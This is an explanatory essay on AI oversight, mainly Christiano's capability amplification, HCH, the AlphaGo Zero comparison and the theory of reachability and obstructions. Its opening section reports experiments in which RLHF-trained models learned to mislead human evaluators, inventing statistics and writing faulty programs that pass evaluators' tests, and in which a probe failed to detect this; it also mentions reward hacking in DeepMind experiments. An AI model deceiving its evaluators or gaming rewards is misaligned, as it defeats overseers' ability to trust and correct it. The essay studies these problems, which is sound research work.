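| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
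|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely changed. With task-specific ratings, the readers ended up wrong more often than chance. The evaluators had not become careless. Readers used their full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after it. The trained models had become better at defending wrong answers, for instance by inventing statistics or keeping a false argument consistent. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, while an earlier program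 that passed 58.3% of the full set had failed the evaluator's first test.

As a control, Wen and colleagues trained models that were rewarded for actual correctness. Those models improved at the tasks, and people's acceptance of their wrong outputs rose much less. This suggests that the main cause was the flawed reward rather than reinforcement learning itself. The argument about searching for high ratings predicts the same result.

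The experiment shows less about the overseer Christiano had in mind, Hugh, who gets a few hours at a desk, because these evaluators had only minutes. People without a time limit supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so evaluators with more time could have caught many of the errors. The models were also small, with about seven billion parameters each.

Wen and colleagues also tested a transparency tool called a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. Researchers at Anthropic had developed a probe that was almost perfect at detecting faulty programs from a model deliberately trained to write them. A similar probe did little better than guessing on Wen and colleagues' model, which nobody had trained to deceive. This result fits the earlier worry that an overseer who looks for bad intentions will miss errors that training has rewarded by accident.

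The 2025 DeepMind experiments add evidence of the same gap. In Test-driven Development, ordinary training raised the measured reward while the programs did badly on good tests, although the rater was a language model and the hack took two steps. *MONA* also discusses a 2025 proposal by Liang and colleagues to show overseers the simulated outcome of an AI system's advice before they rate it. This could expose advice that is flattering but harmful. However, it also makes approval depend on outcomes, which is how reward hacking returned in the loan task.

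### Mathematics that few people can check

Even with more time, most people could not judge some of what AI systems now produce. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, the manuscripts include a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a well-known problem in theoretical computer science, and a claimed solution to an operator algebra problem open since the 1940s. Mathematicians had confirmed neither, and expert review of major results typically takes months or years.

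Some of the proofs come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026), about 42% of the main results have one. If each family has one main result, roughly 156 have a Lean version and 216 don't. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean version might contain errors. On 7 October, after someone found a sign error in a proof, it withdrew three manuscripts, leaving 719, and revised fourteen others.

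A Lean proof can be checked without relying on human approval. Lean accepts a step only if it follows from the premises and the rules, so a persuasive style doesn't help the model, and the check works however the model found the proof. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the problem they meant to solve, and judge whether the result is new and important. Every result in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a smaller release from August 2026, had a Lean certificate, but experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

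Exame's *OpenAI divulga 722 manuscritos matemáticos criados por IA ainda não lançada* (2026) reports that an independent advisory group of mathematicians that OpenAI consulted about the release did not endorse the proofs and insisted that people still need to understand and collectively verify such work. About 58% of the main results have no formal version, so human checking is so far the only way to establish that they are correct. It is also the only way so far to check a forty-year research plan or a proposed law, which nobody knows how to state in Lean.

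## What capability amplification is

Christiano's post of 2 October 2016, *Capability amplification*, is about how to specify what an AI system should do when neither a formal check nor human judgement is enough.

### Definitions that Christiano rejected

Christiano wanted powerful AI to improve on both human abilities and human judgement, which ruled out asking it to imitate people or to take the actions that look good to them.

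Simple goals, such as minimising the chance that a bridge falls down or picking the winning move, don't limit a system to what people can do or recognise. But a system whose only goal was to keep the bridge up might close it to traffic permanently. An exact statement of what people really want would be enormously complicated, and writing it would be a massive project. A philosopher could define good behaviour by its consequences over decades, but those consequences come too late to train a learning algorithm.

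Christiano thought the most plausible alternative was inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their behaviour. He expected it to leave hard philosophical problems unsolved and to need something like amplification anyway. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei later explained one difficulty in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (2018): to do better than people, such a system would have to predict what they would prefer if their thinking were less limited. That takes a very detailed model of human thought, and observation can't establish which model is correct, because nobody sees people's true preferences directly.

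### Using one policy to build a better one

Christiano's alternative was to specify a way to turn any given policy into a better one, rather than to define what makes a policy good. The capability amplification problem is to use a policy A to implement a new policy, A⁺, that is strictly better than A.

Implementing A⁺ means running a process that receives an observation o[1] and produces an action a[1], then receives o[2] and produces a[2], and so on. The process may start any number of agents that follow policy A, copy them, and exchange messages with them. People may also take part, using any other tools they have, and may ignore A and work from scratch if that is easier.

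The process has a time limit, which Christiano set at one day for concreteness. He assumed that A needs one second per episode (one complete run), so a process that ran copies of A one after another could complete 86,400 runs. The definition sets no limit on how many copies run at once. When the day is over, the process gives an empty response, "nil", to every further observation, so one way for A⁺ to be better than A is to handle longer sequences of observations.

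"Better" refers only to what a policy does, not to how much computation it uses, and Christiano expected A⁺ to use a huge amount. He counted one policy as at least as good as another if people would be at least as happy with it in any situation they think might arise in practice. A⁺ would not meet this standard if it solved a thousand problems that were too hard for A but failed at one easy task that A could do.

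The starting policy can be arbitrarily weak. Christiano wrote ∅ for the policy that always outputs nil. Because ∅ gives people no help, ∅⁺ is what they can do in the time allowed with their other tools.

### The salt and sugar example

Christiano illustrated the definition with a question-answering system and a time limit of twenty seconds. The question is whether table salt or table sugar is more soluble in water. A, asked directly, answers "I don't know". A person with access to A then does the following:

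1. He asks A how to quantify solubility in water. A answers that one measures how much of the substance can dissolve in a fixed quantity of water.
2. He asks how much table salt will dissolve in a litre of water. A answers 360 grams.
3. He asks how much sugar will dissolve in a litre of water. A answers 2 kilograms.
4. He compares the two amounts and replies that sugar is about six times more soluble than salt.

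By definition, A⁺'s answer is whatever answer the process has reached when time runs out, so the reply in step 4 is A⁺'s answer. (The exact ratio is 2,000 ÷ 360, or about 5.6.) A had both of the facts it needed but could not combine them in one call, so answering the question took three calls and a little arithmetic.

The person does most of the reasoning in this example. He decides what to ask, recognises when he has enough information and makes the comparison, while A only supplies facts. For copies of A to do the same without him, one copy would have to decide what to ask first, and another would have to compare 2 kilograms with 360 grams. Christiano did not specify whether A could do either.

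The improvement also depends on A's answers being right. If A had misplaced the decimal point and answered 3,600 grams for salt, the same procedure would have given the answer that salt is nearly twice as soluble as sugar, which is worse than "I don't know".

### What the process may use

The general definition allows the process to use A, a human and any tools. This makes amplification easy while A is weak, because a person who does better than A can do the task herself. Amplification becomes hard when A is better than she is at most things, since any improvement then has to come from how she combines A's answers.

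In an appendix, Christiano asked what the human contributes. He wrote H for the behaviour of a human with all tools other than A, over a fixed period such as one day. An amplification procedure is then a simple computation that can call on H and A. If the procedure starts from nothing, written ∅, the first amplified policy, ∅⁺, calls only on H. The next, ∅⁺⁺, calls on H and ∅⁺, but replacing ∅⁺ with its own computation leaves ∅⁺⁺ calling only on H as well. The same substitution works at every later stage, so every policy amplified from ∅ is a combination of many such periods of human work.

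The version that uses H alone is useful for defining a policy precisely, but nobody could run it for more than a few stages. Suppose each human puts ten questions to the policy from the previous stage. Then ∅⁺ takes one human day, ∅⁺⁺ takes 1 + 10 = 11, and ∅⁺⁺⁺ takes 1 + 10 × 11 = 111. The tenth policy in the sequence takes more than a billion human days. The human would also run out of time, because she has only one day and ∅⁺ may need a whole day to answer.

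The strictest version builds A⁺ only from copies of A. No human chooses the questions or notices when two answers conflict, so A must do all of this itself, one small part at a time. Christiano sketched several schemes of this kind. In the simplest, one copy writes a hint for a second copy, which then chooses the action. His *AI alignment topics*, a list of research he wanted to fund, similarly describes amplification as using a number of "pretty good, pretty smart" AIs to implement a better and smarter one.

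A strict version can still involve people if A is a person's policy. Christiano thought this was the most worthwhile experiment to run in 2016. An experimenter would let A be, for example, a human thinking for an hour, and try to get many such humans to do things together that none of them could do alone. Christiano acknowledged that this is in a sense the general problem of organising human collaboration. He proposed concentrating on the cases where amplification was most likely to fail, above all problems with concepts slightly too complicated for any one participant to understand.

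If a person with AI assistants does better than the assistants alone, the improvement may come entirely from the person. An experiment therefore has to use the strict version to show that copies can achieve together what one copy cannot.

### One step in a longer cycle

A⁺ may take a day to do what A does in a second, so amplification alone doesn't produce a practical system. Christiano planned to combine it with *reward engineering*, the design of the score that a system learns to maximise. The combined process works as follows:

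1. Begin with A₀, the policy ∅ that always outputs nil.
2. Amplify A₀ to obtain A₀⁺.
3. Use reward engineering to define a reward function, and use it to train a new agent, A₁, that is better than A₀.
4. Amplify A₁ to obtain A₁⁺, and continue in the same way.

Amplification is the step from A₀ to A₀⁺, which gains ability at the cost of speed. The training that produces A₁ is distillation, which recovers the speed and usually loses some of the ability. Reward engineering connects the two by turning the slow system's judgements into scores for training. Distillation can also do without a reward, by training the fast model to predict the slow system's answers. The whole cycle came to be called iterated amplification. *Problems with Amplification/Distillation*, a critique of Christiano's approach, writes it as

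A[n+1] = Distil(Amplify(H, A[n]))

This cycle is meant to provide what approval-directed agents lacked, an overseer that can stay ahead of the agent as both improve. An amplified version of the previous agent oversees each new one, so the overseer can keep its lead if amplification works.

The distilled agent may work differently from the amplified system. As Christiano and colleagues point out, training keeps the answers and discards the smaller questions that led to them, so the agent may learn to treat the problem as a whole. An agent trained on the salt and sugar answer could reply at once that sugar is about six times more soluble. A person could then use that reply as a single step in answering a harder question.

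Christiano had previously called amplification "bootstrapping" or "policy amplification". He dropped "policy amplification" because one can improve a policy in ways other than capability, such as reliability and security. "Bootstrapping" already had many other uses. Christiano himself had used it in 2014 for the whole cycle, in which amplification is only one step.

### AlphaGo Zero as an example

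A year after Christiano's post, DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned to play Go without studying human games. The next day, in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, Christiano called it a proof of concept for his strategy.

The program's neural network looks at a position *s* and produces two outputs. One is a probability for each possible move, written *p*. The other is *v*, an estimate of how likely the current player is to win. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how the program uses the network many times before each move, in a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. It runs 1,600 simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds. Each simulation begins at the current position and moves down a tree of possible continuations, always taking the move *a* with the highest value of

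Q(s, a) + U(s, a), where U(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a))

Q is the average value of the positions the search has reached through that move. P is the probability the network first gave the move, and N is the number of times the search has tried it. U therefore directs the search towards moves with a high P and a low N. When a simulation reaches a position new to the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates the averages for the moves that led there. After the last simulation, the program gives each move a new probability, π, based on how often the search tried it.

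For example, suppose the network gives move X a probability of 40% and move Y 10%. The search finds that X leads to trouble a few moves later, so it tries X in 200 of its 1,600 simulations and Y in 1,200. In the simplest case, where π is proportional to the number of tries, X gets a probability of 12.5% and Y gets 75%. Training then adjusts the network to give probabilities closer to these without searching. The next search starts from better guesses, so its 1,600 simulations can find further improvements, and *p* "chases this moving target", in Christiano's words.

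Christiano matched the parts of the program to the parts of his own scheme:

| In capability amplification | In AlphaGo Zero |
|---|---|
| The policy A | The network's outputs, *p* and *v* |
| The amplification procedure | Tree search, together with playing on to see who wins |
| The amplified policy A⁺ | The moves chosen after the search |
| Distillation | Training the network to match the search |

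Christiano used "rollout" to mean playing on to see who wins. In Go programs, the word usually means a fast, random game from the current position to the end. Silver and Hassabis (2017) explain in *AlphaGo Zero* that the program doesn't use those. It gets its information about winners from the full games it plays against itself.

Search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. After 40 days of training, the DeepMind team tested the network by itself, always playing the move with the highest probability. It reached a rating of 3,055 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about 75% of games. This was slightly below the 3,144 rating of the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion in 2015. With search and five seconds per move, AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185, the highest rating in the tournament.

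Distillation can lose much of the strength that search adds. By the same figures, after 40 days of learning to match the search, the network was still 2,130 points weaker without search than with it. Some of that gap is probably because the tournament allowed much more time than the 0.4 seconds reported for a search in the program's first training run. The cycle still worked because each new network only had to be good enough to make the next search stronger.

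*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (2017), by Anthony and colleagues, had described the same cycle a few months earlier under the name expert iteration. A slow "expert" finds good moves by searching, and a fast "apprentice" learns to imitate the expert and then guides the expert's next search. Anthony's group compared this to a person who develops intuition by studying examples and then uses it to direct further analysis. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) still gives the method as background to a new way of training language models to reason.

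### Where the comparison with Go stops

AlphaGo Zero had a source of information that Christiano's general scheme lacks. Every game of Go ends with a winner, and the rules determine who it is. The formula that the program minimises in training includes this result:

(z − v)² − πᵀ log p + c‖θ‖²

Here z is the result of the game, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. The first term trains the network to predict that result, and the second trains it to match the search. The third keeps the network's weights, θ, from growing too large, and c sets how strongly it does so. The salt and sugar example has no equivalent of z, because nobody weighs any salt to check the answer that the process produces.

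Charlie Steiner pointed out in the comments on *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* that a simulated game has a winner even if both sides play at random. The program therefore gets some true information however bad its moves are, while a question-answering system that consults copies of itself gets none. Christiano agreed that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" in this sense, and more likely to be stable, than iterated amplification in general. Steiner also doubted at first whether the amplified system had anything to search, but he withdrew this objection when he realised that the branches of the tree were meant to be the parts of a task.

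Christiano and colleagues likewise said their method differs from expert iteration mainly in having no external objective. The standard for a good answer comes instead from the human, who reveals it in how she divides up a question and combines the replies. This is why they said a human had to take part. When OpenAI, where Christiano then worked, announced the research, it said that iterated amplification builds up a training signal, while expert iteration strengthens an existing one.

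Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), thought the difference undermined the comparison. In his 2018 critique of Christiano's approach, he argued that AlphaGo keeps playing to win because a precise formula at the end of the search defines winning. He then imagined a Go program without such a formula. This program is a recurrent neural network, which repeatedly feeds its internal state back into itself, and its moves get somewhat better when it runs for longer. An engineer trains a second network to jump straight to the state the first reaches after 100 repetitions, runs the first from there for another 200, and trains again. If the first network would stop improving after some number of repetitions, the cycle will eventually stop producing better moves too, and nothing outside the network shows whether its moves are getting better or worse. Yudkowsky concluded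 that amplification works only if the thing being amplified could become very smart by running for long enough.

Christiano accepted that amplification can do no better than letting a human think for an arbitrarily long time. He did not think this a strong objection, because he expected people, even those who each have only a short time to think, to converge eventually on good enough answers. The disagreement is about how far human thinking would get with unlimited time, and whether many short periods of thought can replace one long one. AlphaGo Zero provides little evidence on either point, because it could keep correcting its play using game results determined by the rules of Go.

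Go also makes it hard to see the difference between being capable and having the right aim. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, observes that people usually rate a Go program only on its ability to win. Outside Go, a system can become more capable while pursuing the wrong goal. Christiano recognised that using tree search to pursue a simple goal in the real world would not keep a system aligned with its users. He hoped that letting a policy think for longer, if it already aimed to be aligned, might make it both smarter and better aligned.

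### Whether amplification is easier than alignment

Christiano gave two reasons to expect amplification to be easier than the general problem of building an AI that does the right thing. Amplification starts with a policy only slightly weaker than the one required, rather than constructing a good policy from scratch. It also doesn't require the stronger policy to run efficiently, so A⁺ can take a day to improve on what A does in a second.

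Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, disputed the first reason in a comment on a 2019 republication of *Capability amplification*. He argued that someone with an efficient way to turn any weak policy into a stronger one could start with a neural network with random weights and apply the method repeatedly until they had solved the whole problem. Since anyone can make such a network, being given a weaker policy to start from would not make the problem easier.

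Shah made an exception for a starting policy that is already aligned and much stronger than a random network, such as a human working on short inputs for a short time. He also saw a lot of potential in the other advantage, plentiful time and computation. He was fairly optimistic that a human who thought for long enough could reach what people now consider superhuman performance. But he noted that amplification also requires the thinking to follow a particular structure.

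AlphaGo Zero began with random weights and became superhuman by learning from the results of its games. The question-answering system that Christiano and colleagues designed also begins by answering at random. Its answers are useless at first, so the amplified system is in effect just the human. The system learns to give the simple answers she can work out unaided. With its help she can then answer slightly harder questions, and the system learns those answers too, and so on. In both cases, the information that the starting policy lacks comes from outside it.

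The strict version uses only copies of A, so it has no such outside source. A thousand copies of a random network that pass messages to each other will just produce random messages. Shah's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that copies alone could amplify any policy, and weaker against a version that starts from a reasonably competent policy, where the open question is how competent A has to be.

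Christiano allowed that the two advantages might be insignificant, and that amplification might contain the hardest parts of alignment. In that case, he thought, aligning an AI would be essentially separate from designing the algorithms that make it intelligent. To make progress on amplification, he suggested studying how a group of agents can split a problem into pieces and work on them separately. He also suggested studying what good reasoning is and how simpler steps combine to produce it, as a mathematical proof reduces a hard problem to a long series of easy steps. He thought researchers should also look for obstructions, meaning abilities that no amount of amplification from a given starting point could reach.

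In 2016, amplification appeared to him less tractable than the other research problems he had outlined, and he thought it was probably a poor choice for machine learning researchers interested in alignment. He thought it might suit people with a philosophical focus who wanted to work on something others would neglect. Liam Donovan, who read the republished post as part of a series on iterated amplification, wrote that this surprised him, because the rest of the series had led him to expect a fairly tractable problem and an excellent research direction.

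By October 2017 Christiano was more hopeful. He called designing amplification that preserves alignment "a tractable problem today", which researchers could study with existing machine learning or with groups of people. AlphaGo Zero had also made ideas easier to test, because researchers could build a candidate amplification procedure into the program's architecture and run experiments to see whether it worked.

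## Reachability, obstructions and the limit of repeated amplification

One round of amplification is supposed to turn a policy into a slightly better one. Christiano's *Capability amplification* also gives a small formal theory of how far repeated rounds could go. A policy is *reachable* if some series of amplifications leads to it, and an *obstruction* is a division between policies that no such series can cross.

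### Reachability

The theory starts from 𝓐, the class of policies that people can implement efficiently, for instance everything a ten-layer neural network can compute. For two policies A and B, A ⪰ B means that A is at least as good as B by Christiano's strict standard, which covers every situation people expect to arise.

A policy C is reachable from A if at least one of these holds:

- A⁺ ⪰ C, so a single amplification is enough.
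- Some policy B in 𝓐 is reachable from A, and C is reachable from B.

In other words, a chain of policies P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ in 𝓐 runs from A to C, with Pᵢ⁺ ⪰ Pᵢ₊₁ at every step. The chain needs intermediate policies because A⁺ may take a day to respond and so usually lies outside 𝓐. Moving from A⁺ to a fast policy B corresponds to distillation, which may lose some ability, so A⁺ only has to match or beat B. Christiano's ideal was an amplification procedure that made every policy in 𝓐 reachable from the empty policy ∅.

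In his own words, each policy in the chain is "no better than" the amplification of the previous one. Shah pointed out in a comment on the post that this wording allows too much, because some pairs of policies are not comparable. Suppose A⁺ can do arithmetic but knows no French, while C speaks French but can't add. C is not better than A⁺, so the wording would allow a step from A to C, even though amplifying A does not produce a policy that knows French. Shah proposed saying instead that the amplification of each policy must be at least as good as the next policy, which is what the formula Pᵢ⁺ ⪰ Pᵢ₊₁ requires.

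Another commenter, Hoagy, suggested an easier solution, which was to compare policies by how happy people would be with them on average, over the situations they expect. Any two policies can then be compared, and one failure at an easy task no longer cancels a thousand successes at hard ones. Hoagy acknowledged that this standard is much weaker. A policy with an excellent average could still do something terrible in a rare situation.

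Chris Leong raised a more serious difficulty, which is that the definition gives no method for choosing which policy to amplify next. It lets you amplify a policy, switch to a worse one, and amplify that instead, and the worse policy may respond better to amplification. For example, A⁺ might give accurate answers with no explanation, while B is slightly less accurate but shows its working. Copies of B could check one another's work, so B⁺ might be better than anything obtained by amplifying A⁺ again. But B would have to be found among an enormous number of inferior policies. Leong doubted that reachability was useful without a method for doing this, and thought finding one was probably intractable.

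### Obstructions

An obstruction divides 𝓐 into two parts, 𝓛 and 𝓗, such that no policy in 𝓛 can be amplified to be at least as good as any policy in 𝓗. Christiano called obstructions "dual" to reachability, meaning that C is unreachable from A exactly when some obstruction separates them. Both directions have short proofs.

Suppose C is a policy other than A that is not reachable from A. Let 𝓛 contain A and every policy reachable from A, and let 𝓗 contain all other policies, including C. If this division were not an obstruction, some B in 𝓛 and some D in 𝓗 would satisfy B⁺ ⪰ D, so D would be reachable from B. Since B is either A or reachable from A, D would also be reachable from A and would belong in 𝓛. This contradicts D being in 𝓗, so the division is an obstruction.

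For the other half, suppose an obstruction has A in 𝓛 and C in 𝓗. A chain from A to C would start in 𝓛 and end in 𝓗, so some step would go from a policy Pᵢ in 𝓛 to a policy Pᵢ₊₁ in 𝓗. That step requires Pᵢ⁺ ⪰ Pᵢ₊₁, which the obstruction rules out, so no such chain exists.

The proof assumes nothing about ⪰, so it also works with Hoagy's averages, but it relies on the second clause in the definition of reachability. Shah first expected a simpler definition, in which you amplify A repeatedly and ask whether the result is ever at least as good as C. He realised that under this definition B could be reachable from A, and C from B, without C being reachable from A. The first half of the proof would then fail.

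Christiano also described obstructions using a function L that gives every policy a score, such as the length of the longest proof it can check. L is an obstruction if there is a threshold such that amplification can't get from a policy that scores below it to one that scores above it.

Christiano wanted research to produce both an amplification strategy that reaches many policies and an obstruction showing that no strategy can reach more. With a convincing obstruction, researchers could ask whether "good behaviour" has a sensible definition for the policies in 𝓗, a question he expected to lead to the most philosophically difficult parts of alignment. A commenter, rmoehn, thought this was circular, because dividing policies into 𝓛 and 𝓗 already requires a definition of good behaviour, and suggested that Christiano must mean amplifying until no further progress is possible and calling everything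 beyond that point 𝓗. The first half of the duality proof constructs 𝓗 this way, but it still uses ⪰, so it assumes that people can compare policies they may be unable to describe.

### A random function in one person's head

Christiano's example of an obstruction is a person whose brain encodes a random function *f*, which assigns 0 or 1 to every possible string of bits. You can read him a string at one bit per second, and he then tells you the value of *f* for that string. There is no other way to evaluate *f*.

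Suppose the amplification procedure lasts N seconds. Let 𝓛 be the set of all policies that someone could implement with an *oracle* for short strings, a device that instantly gives the value of *f* for any string of up to N bits. Amplifying a policy in 𝓛 always produces another policy in 𝓛. The copies of the policy need only the oracle, by assumption, and the oracle can also replace the person, because he can hear at most N bits in N seconds.

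The oracle is useless for a string of N + 1 bits. Because *f* is random, its values for other strings give no information about its value for this one. With Christiano's limit of one day, N is 86,400, and a thousand amplifications help no more than one with a string of 86,401 bits.

Extra copies don't help with a random function because one person has to hear the whole string. Many other functions don't require this. If the person's brain instead computed whether a string contains an odd number of ones, a group could cut a long string into pieces, ask one copy about each piece, and count how many copies answered "odd". This would let the group handle strings much longer than any one copy could hear.

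Leong's difficulty affects this example too. Suppose a policy B responds to every string, of any length, with one of two insults, chosen according to the true value of *f*. People would prefer a policy that politely says it doesn't know, so A⁺ ⪰ B, and B counts as reachable. But anyone who worked out what the insults meant could use B to evaluate *f* for strings of 86,401 bits. The definition therefore lets the chain pick up information that amplification never produced. The obstruction holds if people must be able to train each policy in the chain from the amplified policy before it, because that training can't supply values of *f* that the amplified policy lacks.

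How much such an obstruction matters depends on what *f* encodes. If *f* is just random bits, the obstruction doesn't matter, because other random bits would be just as good. Christiano thinks the worst case is that *f* contains information about how to act effectively, such as how to make accurate predictions. A policy without that information might lose out to one that has it.

### Knowledge of human values

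Christiano also considered the case in which *f* encodes what the person values. A day with someone may be too short to learn their values, however intelligent the questioner is. The person might need a long time to reflect, or the answer might depend on years of neuroscience. Amplification may therefore be unable to reach policies that know more about people than anyone could learn by interacting with H, the human who works for only one day.

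He thought this obstruction might be real but did not consider it important. He thought a policy with only a minimal understanding of human values could easily grasp that people want nothing terrible to happen, that they want to stay in control of the agents they build, and that, within those limits, they want their agent to keep its influence against competitors. Such an agent could keep people in charge and keep its influence until it had learned more about their values, and then help to realise them.

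Christiano accepted that an agent without a detailed understanding of "terrible" would have to be especially cautious or risk doing terrible things in the short term, but he did not regard this as catastrophic. Dmitry Zelensky objected in the comments that misunderstanding "terrible" could itself be catastrophic, because computers think much faster than people, who might not be able to prevent the damage even if they formally remained in control. Christiano's argument depends on the agent being cautious enough in the meantime, and caution is a disadvantage when competitors are less careful.

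### Repeated amplification from nothing

Amplifying ∅ repeatedly gives the sequence ∅⁺, ∅⁺⁺, ∅⁺⁺⁺ and so on, which consists of ever larger combinations of human days. Christiano claimed that this sequence converges to a policy he called Ω. This is a *fixed point*, meaning that amplifying Ω gives Ω again. Nobody could compute Ω, but it has a short description in terms of H and the amplification procedure.

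Christiano wrote that the convergence claim holds "under some simple ergodicity assumptions", which roughly means that the starting point eventually stops affecting the process. He did not state the assumptions or give a proof. Without such assumptions, the claim fails in some simple cases.

Suppose H asks the previous policy every question and gives the opposite answer, or answers "yes" if he gets no reply. Then ∅⁺ answers "yes", ∅⁺⁺ answers "no", ∅⁺⁺⁺ answers "yes", and the sequence never converges. If H instead repeats whatever reply he gets, every policy is a fixed point, so the sequence stays at ∅.

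Suppose instead that a sensible H answers the simplest questions himself and, for any other question, asks only strictly simpler ones. If he always responds in the same way to the same information, ∅⁺ gives final answers to questions of size 1, ∅⁺⁺ to questions of size 2, and the nth policy to questions of size n. Further rounds can't change those answers, so the sequence converges and there is only one possible limit. That limit could still be wrong about many things, since H may make mistakes when dividing questions or combining answers.

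### Humans consulting HCH

Christiano described Ω as very similar to HCH, an idea he had published on 29 January 2016 in *Humans Consulting HCH*. He imagined that Hugh has a machine that answers questions, and that it answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had the same machine. Hugh can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. The name is a recursive acronym, which Yudkowsky suggested. As an equation,

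HCH(Q) = the answer Hugh gives to Q when he can put questions to HCH

HCH appears on both sides of its own definition, so it is also a fixed point. It corresponds to the amplification procedure in which a person asks questions and combines the answers. Other procedures may have a different Ω. HCH also depends on who Hugh is and how long each copy has to think, so it is a family of systems. Christiano considered HCH the best precise definition then available of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he acknowledged plenty of problems with it.

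Richard Kennaway asked in the comments how the process ever stops, since if Hugh responds to a question by asking the machine, the copy inside the machine will do the same. Another commenter, Vaniver, agreed that passing a question on unchanged would go on forever without making progress, but suggested that Hugh could answer the parts he can and split the rest into smaller questions. Given a mathematical conjecture, he might see that three lemmas would let him prove it, and ask about each one separately. The copy who receives the first lemma might need three smaller lemmas, and one of those might be easy enough to prove at once. If the questions might go in circles, Hugh can include with each one the list of questions that led to it.

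When the questions do go in circles, HCH has more than one solution. The commenter cousin_it gave the example of a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into giving the same answer. If every copy gives this answer, every copy behaves as HCH requires. Christiano agreed that specifying H does not single out one solution in such cases. He added that if a bad solution exists, people need to do work to rule it out and shouldn't count on the method to find the good one.

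Computer scientists have a standard way to deal with the same ambiguity in recursive programs. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, study language models that call copies of themselves and define the system's output as the "least" solution of its rules. A question has an answer only if every call needed to answer it eventually returns, so a circular series of questions has no answer. This excludes the universal answer unless someone in the tree produces it from a finite series of questions. Christiano's sequence resembles this approach, since it begins with a policy that answers nothing. But the standard guarantee of convergence doesn't cover cases where H can see that a reply is nil and react to it, as the contrary H did, and Christiano's H can do this.

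The fixed point matters in practice because it is the target of training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a version of iterated amplification that trains a model to imitate its own amplified version, and notes that the limit of this process is HCH. Whether the result serves its users then depends on the people in the tree and the policy they follow.

### Why Ω marks the limit

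Christiano wrote that if there is anything Ω can't do, "then we have found an unreachable policy". This follows if three further conditions hold:

- Comparisons carry over, so that if A ⪰ B and B ⪰ C, then A ⪰ C.
- Ω is at least as good as every policy in the sequence that leads to it.
- Amplification preserves order, so that if A ⪰ B, then A⁺ ⪰ B⁺.

The policies E₀ = ∅, E₁ = ∅⁺, E₂ = ∅⁺⁺ and so on are at least as good, step by step, as those in any chain P₀, P₁, …, Pₙ that starts from ∅. The proof is by induction. E₀ and P₀ are both ∅. If Eᵢ ⪰ Pᵢ, then Eᵢ⁺ ⪰ Pᵢ⁺ because amplification preserves order, and Pᵢ⁺ ⪰ Pᵢ₊₁ by the definition of a chain, so Eᵢ₊₁ ⪰ Pᵢ₊₁. Ω is therefore at least as good as Pₙ. If Ω can't do some task, no reachable policy can do it either.

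Leong's objection applies only if the third condition fails. A worse policy could then respond better to amplification, and a chain that passes through it might reach something beyond Ω. When the condition holds, choosing a worse policy never has an advantage.

Any amplification procedure that starts from ∅ also describes a way for copies of H to work together. So if no arrangement of one-day workers could accomplish a task, amplification can't reach a policy that accomplishes it. Christiano's test case was whether people who had never learned calculus could together write a textbook on general relativity.

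### A matching strategy and obstruction

Researchers have since found a matching pair of the kind Christiano wanted, though only in an idealised setting. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* supplies a strategy, proving that HCH can solve any problem in EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in a number of steps exponential in the problem's length. The proof assumes that each human is a reliable worker who can do any calculation of reasonable length. "Weak" means that the workers exchange ordinary text, whereas in strong HCH their messages can also refer to data too long to include.

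The workers reconstruct the run of a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time on a tape. To find out what the machine is doing at step 1,000, a worker asks three questions about step 999: what state the machine was in and which symbol it was reading, what symbol was to the left, and what symbol was to the right. He then applies the machine's rule once. The workers who receive his questions ask similar ones about step 998, and so on back to step 0, where the answer is known. Each worker sees only a tiny part of the computation, and the questions stay short because even a step number as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ has only about a thousand binary digits.

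Yang and colleagues prove a similar result for language models and add the obstruction. In their system, a model can call a copy of itself, which works in a separate context and returns only its answer. If no context may exceed S tokens, such a system can solve any problem that takes up to about 2ˢ steps, more precisely 2 to the power of a constant times S. They also prove that no other way of organising the calls can exceed this limit, provided that the system's tools are not more powerful. One way to see why is that a context of this length can contain only about 2ˢ different texts, so a copy can receive only about that many different questions. A single computer could work through all of them and record the answers in a table.

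The depth of the recursion limits what the system can solve. When Yang and colleagues allow only a fixed number of levels, the system can solve only problems that a single model could solve by repeatedly summarising its own notes. Reaching the full limit may take an exponential number of levels.

These proofs assume that every copy carries out its small step correctly. They also concern problems that a computer program can solve, all of which break down into such steps. *f* in Christiano's example can't be broken down this way, because only one undivided person can evaluate it. The 2026 paper describes a related limit, which is that recursion can't make a context shorter than the input a single call has to read.

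### What recursion costs

If every copy asks *k* questions and the questions continue for *n* further levels, the lowest level alone contains kⁿ copies. For a tree with *m* levels in all, counting the person at the top, the total is (kᵐ − 1)/(k − 1). With one day of work per copy, this gives the following numbers of human days:

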